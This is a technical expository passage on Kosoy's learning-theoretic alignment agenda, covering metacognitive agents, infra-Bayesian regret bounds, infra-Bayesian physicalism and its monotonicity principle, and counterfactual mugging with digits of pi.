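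M has nothing to do with lamps, so the agent could have learned it before seeing one. Demski had wanted agents to learn by reasoning before they observe, and Kosoy offered this example as a way to do that. Chess programs use a similar pair. A short program can work out an endgame from the rules by searching every continuation, and a very large stored table gives the same results immediately.

The example counts runs and observations, but not the work of searching for P2 among 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ candidates, which no computer could test one by one. The runs also don't prove that P1 and P2 agree on every number, but the agent only needs them to agree on the numbers the machine shows.

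Kosoy proposed turning the example into a general guarantee. Take any mathematical hypothesis M and any hypothesis H about the physical world. The agent should come to earn as much as M and H together guarantee, once it has seen

- enough physical observations for the complexity of H, and
- enough outputs of programs for the complexity of M.

Here a hypothesis has a complexity of n bits if the agent initially gives it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. Under the proposed bound, the number of physical observations the agent would need for the lamp is proportional to 100 bits, and the number of program runs is proportional to 10,000. The bound would count a chess beginner's thinking separately from the games played, but it would not specify which programs the beginner should run. Kosoy offered it as a plausible target and did not prove it.

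Running programs is also safer than experimenting. An agent that may fall off a cliff can't learn about cliffs by trial and error. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that finding the best plan in a world with irreversible mistakes is intractable even when the agent has only a few simple hypotheses. A metacognitive agent could simulate many possible worlds and look for a rough rule that keeps it safe in all of them. Kosoy assumes that running most programs does no lasting harm, with exceptions such as code that exploits a hardware fault.

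### Hypotheses that leave most programs open

No program can compute the full truth about what all programs output. The agent can use only computable hypotheses, so the full truth is never among them, and learning about programs is not realizable. Demski's mathematician was in the same position with the theorems of arithmetic.

Access to a computer removes one obstacle to learning about the physical world. A limited agent can't evaluate an exact model of its surroundings, but "the world behaves as this program does" can be a short hypothesis even if the program would take a thousand years to run. If the world is computable, the agent can have the right hypothesis about it and be unsure only of what the program outputs. The proposal therefore turns some empirical uncertainty into logical uncertainty, although it was meant to treat logical uncertainty as ordinary learning.

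The agent can still learn that P1 and P2 agree. M is an incomplete hypothesis, which specifies that their outputs match and leaves everything else open, including what P1 outputs. Formally, it is the set of all probability distributions over program outputs under which P1 and P2 always match. Most of these distributions give some probability to outputs that the programs don't have, much as Hacking's bettor considered ten possible digits.

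Infra-Bayesianism is the theory Kosoy uses to choose actions with hypotheses like this. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the expected value of a payoff f under a set of distributions Ψ as the lowest that any member of the set gives:

E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], over all μ in Ψ.

The agent takes the action with the best worst case. Suppose it is about to run a series of programs and knows only that each prints 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. Before each run, it can take 45 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if the program prints 0. The ticket could be worth as little as 40 cents or as much as 70, so the agent takes the 45 cents. An agent that averaged over the range would use a probability of 0.45, value the ticket at 55 cents and choose it. If the true probability stayed at 0.6, that agent would earn an average of only 40 cents per run.

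In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that she doesn't average because averaging leads back to ordinary Bayesian learning, which guarantees good results only in environments that match something in the prior. The incomplete hypothesis covers any environment where the probability stays within the range, even if it changes in response to what the agent does.

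Preparing for the worst looks too cautious, but the agent can have several true hypotheses at once. If the probability of a 1 also never exceeds 0.4, a narrower hypothesis guarantees 60 cents for the ticket. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against each hypothesis separately:

regret = (number of rounds × best guaranteed reward per round) − expected total reward,

in the worst environment that the hypothesis allows. Over 1,000 rounds, taking the 45 cents every time gives no regret against the wide range but $150 against the narrow one. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis has to learn to take the ticket.

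Updating a set of distributions takes more care than updating one. Suppose a program prints A with probability 1/3, and otherwise prints B or C, but the agent doesn't know how the remaining 2/3 is divided between them. If the output is C, the agent gets $1. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the output isn't C, and must bet on A or B to win $1. Before the program runs, a plan to bet on B has an expected payoff of exactly $2/3, because it wins $1 if the output is B or C. A plan to bet on A wins $1 if the output is A or C, but guarantees an expected payoff of only $1/3, because the probability of C may be zero.

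The agent then learns that the output isn't C. If it conditions each distribution separately, A still has probability at least 1/3, but B might have probability 0, so the agent would switch its bet to A and abandon the better plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the infra-Bayesian rule that prevents this. The rule adds what the agent would have earned in the eliminated cases to the value of each distribution. Distributions that make B unlikely make C likely, so they get a larger addition, and the agent still bets on B. When a hypothesis contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. It works the same way whether the agent saw the output of a program or the colour of a lamp.

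### Four complaints about logical induction

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that metacognitive agents are closely related to MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, and makes four complaints about logical induction.

Kosoy objects mainly that logical induction concerns only belief, while she wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals. The objection is fair, because a logical inductor gets no more credit for learning that P1 and P2 agree than for learning something about a remote digit of pi, even if the agent's reward depends only on the lamp. Oesterheld and colleagues changed this by having bettors promise rewards, so the objection doesn't rule out using a market. But their guarantees, like Garrabrant's, hold only in the long run.

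She also complains that logical induction gives no useful rate of convergence, and that it learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which is "bound to be astronomically inefficient". The missing rate is a real weakness. The second complaint needs qualifying, because prices can be accurate long before the relevant theorems appear in the sequence. But the traders' bets settle only when those theorems appear, and nobody can ask for the one that matters now. The agent watching the lamp, by contrast, chooses to run P1 because P1 bears on its reward.

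No program can compute how long a logical inductor's prices for arithmetic will take to settle. Kosoy's proposed guarantee avoids this problem because it is weaker. It covers how much evidence the agent needs for a hypothesis of a given complexity, but not when the agent will know whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

Another complaint is that logical induction is not concerned with computational complexity. This is fair of the algorithm, which needs far more time than the traders it has to withstand, but too strong for the criterion, which relies on a time limit for traders. Kosoy's approach has not yet done better, since Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient either.

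The remaining complaint is that a logical inductor doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns. It gives more influence to traders who have done well, but its procedure for setting budgets and prices never changes. A metacognitive agent could notice that the fast equivalents of slow programs often follow a common pattern. If this cut the description of the next P2 from 10,000 bits to 500, the agent would need about eight hours of runs instead of a week. Kosoy has since defined this ability. For any belief that a program can express, the agent must be able to learn that the belief is right and then learn faster by relying on it. Nobody has shown that a practical algorithm meets this definition.

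### Learning about programs by asking questions

The agent also needs a family of hypotheses about programs that it can search in a reasonable time. Kosoy suggests starting with automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton reads its input one symbol at a time, moves between states according to fixed rules, and gives an answer that depends on the state it ends in.

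A learner can efficiently learn an unknown automaton if it can ask two kinds of question. It can ask for the automaton's output on a particular input, and it can propose an automaton and receive a counterexample if the proposal is wrong. The number of questions grows polynomially with the number of states.

Suppose an unknown program answers "yes" if the number of 1s in its input is a multiple of three. The learner finds that the empty input gives "yes", and that 1 and 11 both give "no". It proposes an automaton with two states, which answers "yes" until it reads a 1 and "no" from then on. The input 111 is a counterexample, because the program answers "yes" to it. The learner now knows that 1 and 11 must lead to different states, since adding another 1 gives "no" after 1 and "yes" after 11. It adds a third state, and the new automaton is correct for every input, however long.

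An agent with a computer can get a particular answer by running the program. Nobody supplies counterexamples, but Kosoy describes two ways to get them. If the agent only needs to be right about most inputs of some kind, it can test its proposed automaton on random ones. An automaton that is wrong on 1% of these inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If the agent has to answer a series of questions, it can answer each with its current automaton and use every mistake as a counterexample. The theory gives a limit on the total number of mistakes.

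Kosoy suggests tree automata in particular, which read nested expressions from the inside out. A tree automaton with two states, "true" and "false", can evaluate any combination of "and", "or" and "not". An agent could learn its ten rules, one for each line of the truth tables, by running ten tiny programs. The agent would then expect "A or B" to print "true" whenever A or B does, even if it had run neither A nor B.

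Oesterheld and colleagues' agent could rely on "one conjecture or the other" to choose an encryption method only after such reasoning had worked in earlier choices. An agent that had learned the rule for "or" from programs could apply it the first time it faced such a choice. But those programs would all be ones that finish, and the agent would need some reason to extend the rule to conjectures that no program can check.

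Automata are also much weaker than programs in general. No finite automaton can check whether an arbitrary string contains as many 0s as 1s, because that requires counting without limit. A machine with a short description can have a huge number of states. A 40-bit counter has about a trillion, so a method would be impractical if the number of questions it asks grew with the number of states. Kosoy wants a method where the number of questions grows with the length of the description instead, and lists this as a topic for research.

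### The theorems so far

Since 2024 Kosoy and others have proved much more about incomplete hypotheses, starting with problems called multi-armed bandits. An agent faces several slot machines, pulls one arm at a time and tries to earn as much as it can. In the ordinary version, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives a standard regret bound for N pulls of k arms, with rewards between −1 and 1:

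regret ≤ 8√(k × N × ln N) + 3k.

For ten arms and a million pulls, the bound is about 94,000, or 0.09 per pull, and the bound per pull approaches zero as the number of pulls grows. Unlike the theorems about logical inductors, this one applies to a specified number of rounds.

In Kosoy's version, each arm has a fixed set of distributions, and an adversary picks one from the set on every pull. She proves that an agent can still learn when its hypotheses have a certain linear structure. Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to a much wider class of decisions and improve several bounds. In one setting, the agent moves through a finite number of situations in each episode, and an adversary influences what happens next. The earlier bound for this setting grew like T^(2/3) over T episodes, while theirs grows like √T. At a million episodes, this factor falls from 10,000 to 1,000, though the new bound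 depends more heavily on the number of situations.

Their method of prediction is itself a market, partly inspired by logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who reliably makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions violate it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep winning, since it would end up with more than all the money, so the predictions can't keep violating a true hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 99% chance that the total error over all rounds stays below

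ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.01) ≈ 12.2,

on a scale where the worst possible error in one round is 1. A million hypotheses would raise the limit only to about 19.

Incomplete hypotheses also need a safeguard that ordinary ones don't. Suppose an arm pays 0.8 on average, and a true hypothesis gives only a lower bound of 0.7 on that average. If the market keeps predicting 0.9, its predictions are consistent with the hypothesis but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when rewards fall short of the market's predictions. With 99% probability, the predictions then exceed the true expected rewards by less than 0.05 per round on average over 10,000 rounds.

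In a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that these results connect infra-Bayesianism with Garrabrant's kind of induction and sketch a unified picture of the two. The market shows that Garrabrant's central idea can give guarantees for a finite number of rounds. But the theorems limit only how much the agent must observe, not how long it must compute, and a theory that attributes logical uncertainty to limited computing time must eventually account for both. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast algorithm could achieve a similar bound for the problem with episodes.

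None of these results covers beliefs about computations. Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, and it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learners. However, it handles only problems where the situation never changes and there are finitely many outcomes, such as simple bandits. Kosoy's *video lectures on the learning theoretic agenda* (2024) cover metacognitive agents only by pointing to an older recorded talk. In her comment on the agenda, she wrote that the framework seemed increasingly important but that an in-depth analysis was "still pending".

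Kosoy argues that it isn't easy to extend the existing theorems to programs by treating running one as just another action. In the lamp example, a theorist could remove the outputs of programs from the hypotheses and keep only what the hypotheses imply about the lamp. An agent that knows H1 but treats P1's output as completely open can guarantee only 50 cents an hour, by guessing at random, so an agent that never used its computer would satisfy the theory. A theorist could instead compare the agent with one that already knows every program's output. The agent would then have to name every colour correctly as soon as it knew H1, with no time to find P2. Kosoy wants a standard between these two, under which the agent has a week to learn M and must then use it.

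She adds that a sufficiently contrived hypothesis could express the right standard within the existing framework, but thinks nobody would find it without starting from metacognitive agents. So even on her account, a theory of learning about the outside world covers the outputs of programs only if someone explicitly adds them and says what the agent may assume about them.

### How much logic the prior contains

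In 2019, Kosoy proposed giving the agent a prior under which programs produce consistent answers. She said the prior could also include some information about what programs mean, which would bring it closer to logic. A defender of a separate theory can object that the agent then has some logic built in, just as a logical inductor has the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

The objection is weak if "consistent" means only that the same program always gives the same output. An agent could learn this by running programs twice, much as it might learn that a stone always sinks. Every learner also has to trust some things from the start, such as its records of past observations, and nobody concludes from this that weather forecasting needs its own theory.

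It is stronger when consistency covers relations between different programs. The agent learned "or" from ten examples only because a tree automaton computes the value of a whole expression from the values of its parts. Choosing tree automata meant assuming in advance that programs behave this way. That still assumes less than building in the truth tables would, because the agent could have learned the rules for a different connective just as easily.

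In her later notes, Kosoy requires the possible outputs of programs to be only "weakly consistent", which means the conditions on them must be weak enough for efficient learning. She doesn't specify the conditions and allows that there may be none. Even the full rules for "and", "or" and "not" did not protect Demski's mathematician from the troll. Weaker conditions are easier to satisfy, but they leave the agent with more to learn about how claims are related. Someone has to choose the conditions, and defenders of the separate view can say that this choice is a large part of what they mean by a theory of logical uncertainty. Nobody can tell how much logic the agent needs until someone fixes the conditions and proves a regret bound for them.

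Kosoy also suspects that mathematics is special as something to learn, because there is always more structure to find. This is hard to state precisely, because an agent can always memorise one more output, and that shouldn't count as finding structure. Memorising one fact can even let it predict infinitely many programs. If it knows that 2 + 2 = 4, it can predict every program of the form "if 2 + 2 = 4, print 0; otherwise do something else". Kosoy therefore conjectures that for any true hypothesis about programs, there is a stronger true one that the agent could not reach by adding any finite number of observed outputs. She thinks this is very probable but has not proved it. If she is right, an agent will never run out of patterns like the one connecting P1 and P2, whereas it could learn all of the behaviour of a lamp that followed a simple repeating cycle.

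## A universe that runs programs: infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy's agent with an attached computer treats the computer as separate from the world the agent is learning about. In reality, the computer and the agent are both part of that world, and *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) models them that way. The agent has a single belief about what programs output and what the physical world is like, and from this belief it works out which programs the universe is running.

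The proposal came from a problem with how agents describe the world. The laws of physics describe particles and fields, but an ordinary learning agent's hypotheses are about its own observations, such as the pixels of its camera. To use physics, the agent needs a complicated extra rule for locating the camera in the universe and translating particles into pixels. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera. "When every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" is a short addition to a hypothesis about pixels, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses has to take it seriously. The same addition would be very complicated to state in terms of particles, because nothing in physics singles out that camera.

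Kosoy and Appel therefore let hypotheses describe the world without mentioning the agent's point of view. The agent locates itself in that world by looking for its own program, so they had to define what it means for a universe to run a program.

### One belief about programs and physics

The definition uses three objects.

- **Γ** is the set of all possible assignments of outputs to programs. With three programs that each print 0 or 1, Γ has 2³ = 8 members, and only one of them is correct.
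- **Φ** is the set of possible states of the physical world, where a state covers its whole history. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one might describe atoms and another tennis balls.
- **Θ**, a hypothesis, is a set of probability distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a member of Γ and x is a member of Φ. The agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set, like any infra-Bayesian agent.

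Strictly, the probabilities in a member of Θ may add up to less than 1, which lets the agent remove possibilities without rescaling the rest. Each assignment also gives an output to programs that never finish, which is harmless because the agent will never see anything that contradicts that output.

Suppose someone types in a program that prints 1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd and 0 if it is even. A sensible hypothesis gives probability only to pairs in which the screen shows what the program outputs. The agent is unsure of both y and x, and it can learn about both from one look at the screen.

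The bridge transform adds a third item, α, to each pair in such a hypothesis. α is the set of assignments that the physical world leaves open. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. If every assignment in α gives 63, the universe has run that computation. If one gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

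A distribution over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), if it passes two tests:

1. The assignment y is always a member of α.
2. Take any rule that replaces assignments with other assignments. Apply it to y, leave α and x alone, and delete the cases where the new assignment is not in α. Θ must allow the resulting distribution over pairs (y, x).

So if the world does not settle what a program outputs, it must be possible to change the output without changing the world.

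### One program and one visible bit

The smallest example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a physical world of one visible bit. The program is running if α is {0} or {1}, and idle if α is {0, 1}.

Suppose first that the bit copies the output, so the hypothesis allows only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the program were not running while the bit was 0, α would be {0, 1}, and the second test would let us change the output from 0 to 1 while the bit stayed at 0. This would give the pair (1, 0), which the hypothesis forbids. So α must be {0} when the bit is 0 and, for the same reason, {1} when the bit is 1, which means the universe is running the program in both cases.

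Now suppose the bit is a fair coin toss unrelated to the program, and the hypothesis leaves the program's output completely open. If we replace an output of 0 with 1, the bit is still a fair coin toss, which the hypothesis allows, so the program may be idle. But α = {0} also passes, because the replacement produces an output outside α and we delete it. The agent can therefore conclude only that the program might be idle.

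There are also cases in between. Write p₀(x) and p₁(x) for the probability of the bit x when the program outputs 0 and 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that the greatest probability of the program being idle is

1 − ½ × (|p₀(0) − p₁(0)| + |p₀(1) − p₁(1)|).

| How the bit behaves | Chance of a 1 if the output is 0 | Chance of a 1 if the output is 1 | Greatest probability that the program is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
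| Copies the output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies it with 10% errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the middle row, the bit behaves as if a device copied the program's output 80% of the time and tossed a coin otherwise. The program has to run only when the device copies its output.

This works because the hypothesis assigns no probabilities to the outputs. Suppose it assigned each output a probability of 1/2, and the bit was still an unrelated coin toss. If the program were certain to be idle, we could replace every output of 0 with 1, making an output of 1 certain. But the hypothesis gives that output a probability of only 1/2, so the greatest probability of the program being idle falls from 1 to 1/2. With a million equally likely outputs, it would be one in a million. In the comments on the 2021 post, Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities the transform treats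 more or less every program as always running.

This makes betting on digits of pi awkward. An agent whose hypothesis gave each possible value of a remote digit a probability of exactly 10% would have to assign a probability of at most 10% to nothing in the universe depending on that digit. Kosoy and Appel discuss a related worry, that any fact about programs included in a hypothesis counts as physically settled, so which programs are "running" seems to depend on what the agent knows. They reply that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned a fact, something physical does depend on that fact. This reply is reasonable for an agent that has worked out the digit, but less so for one that has only noticed that digits of pi are evenly spread.

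### What programs output and which ones run

The agent's program takes everything the agent has observed so far and returns an action. Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, how this lets the agent tell what a hypothesis predicts the agent will see. Suppose the agent is about to enter a room that may be red. It considers two possibilities, that its program responds to a red room by raising the left hand and that it responds by raising the right. If the physical world would differ between the two under the hypothesis, then the hypothesis says the universe is running the agent's program on the input "red room", and so predicts that the agent will see a red room.

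We can describe a covered coin in the same way. Seeing heads means that the universe runs the agent's program on the input "heads". So the agent's uncertainty about the coin is uncertainty about α, which specifies what the universe has computed, while its uncertainty about a digit of pi is uncertainty about y, which specifies what programs output.

The physical states Φ may be unnecessary, since the agent's losses depend only on y and α. When a reader of the 2021 post asked what Φ was for, Kosoy answered that it might be possible to reformulate the theory without it. Ogren's version defines hypotheses directly over pairs (y, α), so all uncertainty is about computation, both what programs output and which of them the universe runs. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is certain of the one mathematical description that fits its universe, so it knows exactly how the physical world depends on y, and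 all its remaining uncertainty comes from y.

The agent reasons about the two in much the same way. To suppose that a program outputs 0, it keeps only the distributions that give the other output probability 0. To consider an action, it does the same with the output of its own program. Kosoy also told Filan about a simple guarantee that she thought could be proved. If the agent can find out which universe it is in through a harmless experiment, or what a program outputs by harmlessly running it, it should do as well as if it had known from the start.

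Theories of physics can leave probabilities open too, as theories of mathematics can. Kosoy's account of quantum mechanics gives the usual probabilities for each measurable quantity but leaves open how the quantities are correlated. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the bridge transform to a toy world of this kind to find which copies of an agent the universe is running, where each copy has made different observations.

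But applying the theory still requires specifying which variables belong to mathematics. Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent can infer at least as much about which other programs are running when a variable counts as mathematics as when it counts as physics. It can infer more even when all the probabilities are the same. Suppose a hypothesis leaves the output of a program P open and assigns probability 1/2 to some other bit being 1, independently of P. If the other bit is a coin, this is the coin-toss example again, and P may certainly be idle.

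Now suppose the other bit is the output of a program Q. The second test then also covers replacements that depend on Q's output, including one that makes P's output equal to Q's. If P were certain to be idle, this replacement would make the two outputs always match, but the hypothesis says they are independent. The maximum probability that P is idle therefore drops from 1 to 1/2.

The formalism therefore still distinguishes logical from empirical uncertainty. This gives some support to the view that logical uncertainty needs its own theory, because the test with replacements is a principle about computations that a theory of coin tosses would not need. But the principle only helps to determine which computations happen. It doesn't help someone betting on a digit to estimate the output of a computation. Kosoy told Filan that physicalism adds nothing about "logical uncertainty qua logical uncertainty",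 because the treatment of it comes from infra-Bayesianism and the attached computer.

### An agent that cannot want fewer programs to run

In the 2021 version, an agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it is idle. A more detailed description can always reveal further computations, and the agent never knows that it has reached the last level of detail. For example, a device might secretly toss a coin, then display a program's output if the coin lands heads and the opposite bit if it lands tails. Under a hypothesis that describes only the display, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the program outputs, so the program may be idle. Under a more detailed hypothesis that includes the coin, the coin and the display together reveal the output, so the program must be running.

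This limits which preferences can affect what the agent does. Suppose it loses 10 points if a certain program runs, and can give up 1 point to switch off the only computer known to run it. If it leaves the computer on, the worst case is a loss of 10. If it switches the computer off, the worst case is a loss of 11, because the program might still be running somewhere unnoticed. An agent that chooses the option with the best worst case will therefore leave the computer on. Kosoy and Appel conclude that only preferences for more computation can affect the agent's choices, and call this the monotonicity principle.

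Kosoy considers a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither must be the worst outcome and having both the best. For such an agent, death is always the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. An agent that cares about others cannot prefer that a simulation of someone suffering not run. When a reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, Kosoy's short answer was that she didn't know.

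Kosoy and Appel listed four responses, roughly from most to least plausible. People may not be perfect physicalists, since there was no evolutionary pressure to make them so. The formalism may be wrong. Because an agent has never died before, it may suspect that what looks like death is not the end, and so rank death above the worst case. Or perhaps we should accept the principle and its odd consequences.

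Ogren's 2025 post, with mathematics by Kosoy, changes the formalism by introducing a conservative bridge transform. The transform starts from the distributions in which the world settles as little as possible, and adds back only what the test with replacements and the definition of a hypothesis require. A program is then idle unless the hypothesis gives a reason for it to run. The program still runs when the visible bit copies its output, but it is now definitely idle when the bit is an unrelated coin toss, and the agent can prefer that it be idle.

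The change creates a problem, which Ogren illustrates with a world that has only one physical state. An agent that knows nothing about a program's output concludes that the program is not running. If the agent then narrows its hypothesis to specify that the output is 1, it has to conclude that the program is running. Extra information has led it to a conclusion that it had previously ruled out, which can't happen with the original transform. Kosoy and Appel had rejected a similar fix in 2021 because they expected such problems to interfere with learning. Kosoy also thinks that part of the old restriction remains. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one is not, which limits what anyone can guarantee about its learning.

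### The cost of computing it

Under the revised rules, if two programs are logically equivalent, the universe runs both or neither. In the lamp example, P1 took a minute and P2 took a millisecond to produce the same output. Under a hypothesis that includes their equivalence, a universe that runs P2 also runs P1. "Running" in this theory therefore does not depend on how long a computation takes, although a limited agent is unsure of outputs because it lacks the time to compute them.

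Applying the theory directly would take an enormous amount of computation. With only ten programs that each print 0 or 1, Γ has 1,024 members, and the number of possible sets α is 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸. A practical agent would need hypotheses with enough structure to avoid listing these sets. Kosoy told Filan that the difficulty depends on which hypotheses the agent considers. If it considers every computable hypothesis, no computer can run the agent. A version with limits on computation would be possible but would still need a great deal of it, and some very simple families of hypotheses might allow fast algorithms. She described the general question as "very much open".

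### Writing hypotheses in a new logic

An agent also needs a compact language for its hypotheses. One candidate is Kosoy's infra-Bayesian logic, in which a sentence stands for a set of probability distributions instead of being true or false. "A and B" stands for the distributions in both sets, and "A or B" for those in either set, plus all their mixtures. Adding the mixtures makes no difference to an agent that judges each action by its worst-case expected value, because a mixture's expected value is never lower than that of its worst component.

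The mixtures do change the logic. Suppose a program prints a random bit, and consider three sentences:

- **A:** the chance of a 1 is at most 0.2.
- **B:** the chance of a 1 is at least 0.8.
- **C:** the chance of a 1 is exactly 0.5.

"A or B" allows a chance of 0.5, because an equal mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.5. So "C and (A or B)" is consistent. But no chance satisfies both C and A, or both C and B, so "(C and A) or (C and B)" is a contradiction. In ordinary logic the two sentences are equivalent.

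The simplest version of the logic has no "not" and no "if … then". Kosoy has defined a version that also has "for all" and "there exists", but finds it less natural for describing how an agent's surroundings change. She would prefer a more powerful version, but it is not yet fully defined. Kosoy noticed that its rules for "and" and "for all" fail on infinite sets, because there a tiny change in a belief can produce a large change in what follows from it.

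If Kosoy can repair the logic, it may make consistency faster to check. In ordinary logic, checking whether a set of sentences is consistent is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. Kosoy conjectures that a fast method exists for a restricted form of her logic. She has a candidate algorithm for a related logic, but only part of a proof that it works.

Infra-Bayesian logic would give Demski and Garrabrant something like the combination of logic and probability that they asked for. Its sentences can describe the starting state of a physical system, or how the system changes after an action, as easily as they can describe a program. A defender of the separate view could say that the unified view has had to bring logic back, but this logic is a language for both kinds of hypotheses and does not supply theorems. An agent that used it would still have to learn from somewhere that P1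 and P2 give the same output.

### Learning mathematics before physics

Kosoy has renamed the theory formal computational realism, to bring the name closer to the terms academic philosophers use. She adds that it can be seen as a rejection of physicalism, since it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about what programs output. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* opens a series of posts introducing infra-Bayesianism, the wider framework that the theory belongs to.

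Now that monotonicity has been dealt with, Ogren considers the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism. The theory still needs a definition of regret for physicalist agents and proofs that such agents can keep their regret low. The infra-Bayesian learner that Aryal and colleagues built in 2026 does not fill this gap, because it has no beliefs about programs.

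Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning for these agents. The agent first trains only by running programs, with no contact with the outside world. It then writes a program that will choose its actions there. Experiments in the outside world can do irreversible harm, and Kosoy again ignores the side effects of running programs. The agent therefore starts with fixed prior beliefs about physics, and the guarantee covers only what it learns about mathematics. The guarantee does not require it to learn anything about programs that never finish.

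## Paying up when a digit of pi goes against you

Even if one theory of belief covers both a coin flip and a digit of pi, the two might still call for different decisions. Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment that tests this.

Omega, an imaginary being that reliably predicts what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega explains these rules, reports that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money.

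Before the toss, a player who would pay can expect

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

while a player who would refuse can expect nothing. After the toss, a player who conditions on tails gives heads a probability of 0, so paying looks like a pure loss of $100. Players who condition and then take the best remaining option will refuse, and for that reason they would have received nothing on heads either.

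Before the toss, anyone who could bind themselves to pay would do so. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong, gets the same result without a promise. An updateless agent uses its starting beliefs to choose the best policy, which specifies what to do after each possible observation. It then follows that policy whatever it observes, so it pays. The infra-Bayesian update rule has a similar effect because it keeps track of what the agent would have earned in the cases that the observation ruled out. Kosoy told Filan (2021) that counterfactual mugging is the perfect example of why an agent needs such a rule.

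### Replacing the coin with a digit

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009), Omega uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. Omega has calculated that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to a player who would have paid for an even digit. A player who has not calculated the digit assigns a probability of 1/2 to both even and odd, so a policy of paying again has an expected value of $4,950.

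Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that the coin could have landed either way but the digit could not have been different. In both games, Omega has to find out what the player would do in a case that did not happen. If the coin landed heads, Omega can take the player's decision procedure, change its record of the coin to "tails", and run it. Omega can do much the same with a digit. The 10,001st digit is 5, so Omega might owe the player money. Suppose the player's program calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. Run unchanged, the program would pay. Omega replaces the result of the calculation with "even", sees that the program now refuses, and gives the player nothing. This "surgery" changes one step of a program without changing any fact of arithmetic, so it creates no contradiction.

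The two games become almost identical if Omega chooses the position of the digit at random. About half of all positions hold an even digit, so choosing one at random is practically the same as tossing a coin.

Another argument for paying appeared in the comments on Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). Suppose an AI that can't calculate the digit has to write a successor that can, and the successor will play the game on the AI's behalf. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay if asked, which amounts to deciding whether to risk $100 to win $10,000 if the digit is odd. An AI that would take that bet should write a successor that pays if asked, even though the successor will know by then that the digit is even. If a good decision theory always tells an AI to do what it would have committed itself to doing, an AI in the successor's position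 should pay too.

### What Omega has to imagine

Wei Dai objected to Nesov's argument by asking what happens if Omega uses the number 0 instead of a digit of pi. Zero is even, so Omega asks for $100 and says it would have paid out if zero had been odd. But there is no fact about what anyone would do if zero were odd, so Omega's answer would depend on how somebody had programmed it. There is a fact about what a player would do if *told* that a digit was odd, because Omega can run the player's program with that message as input. Nesov replied that the difference is one of degree. A program gets a remote digit of pi from a single calculation, which is easy to find and replace, while almost everything the program does depends on zero being even.

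That reply is less convincing for a reasoner that knows a lot of mathematics. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, considers how a logical inductor would play. Some of its traders calculate digits of pi with well-known formulas, and others use random sampling, encrypted calculations or programs that check themselves for tampering. Omega can't give them all the same false digit without changing much other mathematics. In practice it would alter the calculations it could find and miss the rest.

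Suppose two agents calculate the digit for themselves and follow the same rule. If an agent gets a different answer from the one Omega states, it concludes that it is only a simulation and pays, because paying in a simulation costs the real agent nothing. Otherwise it refuses. Omega can't find the first agent's calculation, so if the digit is odd, the simulated agent notices the lie and pays, and the real one collects $10,000. Omega can find and alter the second agent's calculation, so the simulated agent believes the digit is even and refuses.

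| Agent | Digit is odd | Digit is even | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Calculates where Omega can't interfere | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Calculates where Omega can interfere | $0 | $0 | $0 |

*Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes from a similar comparison that the problem is unfair, because Omega rewards the details of how an agent thinks and not just what it does. The coin version does differ in this way, since a simulated agent can't work out by thinking that the coin landed heads. But the difference gives an agent little reason to refuse to pay, because an agent that doesn't know whether Omega can interfere gives up at most $50 on average by always paying.

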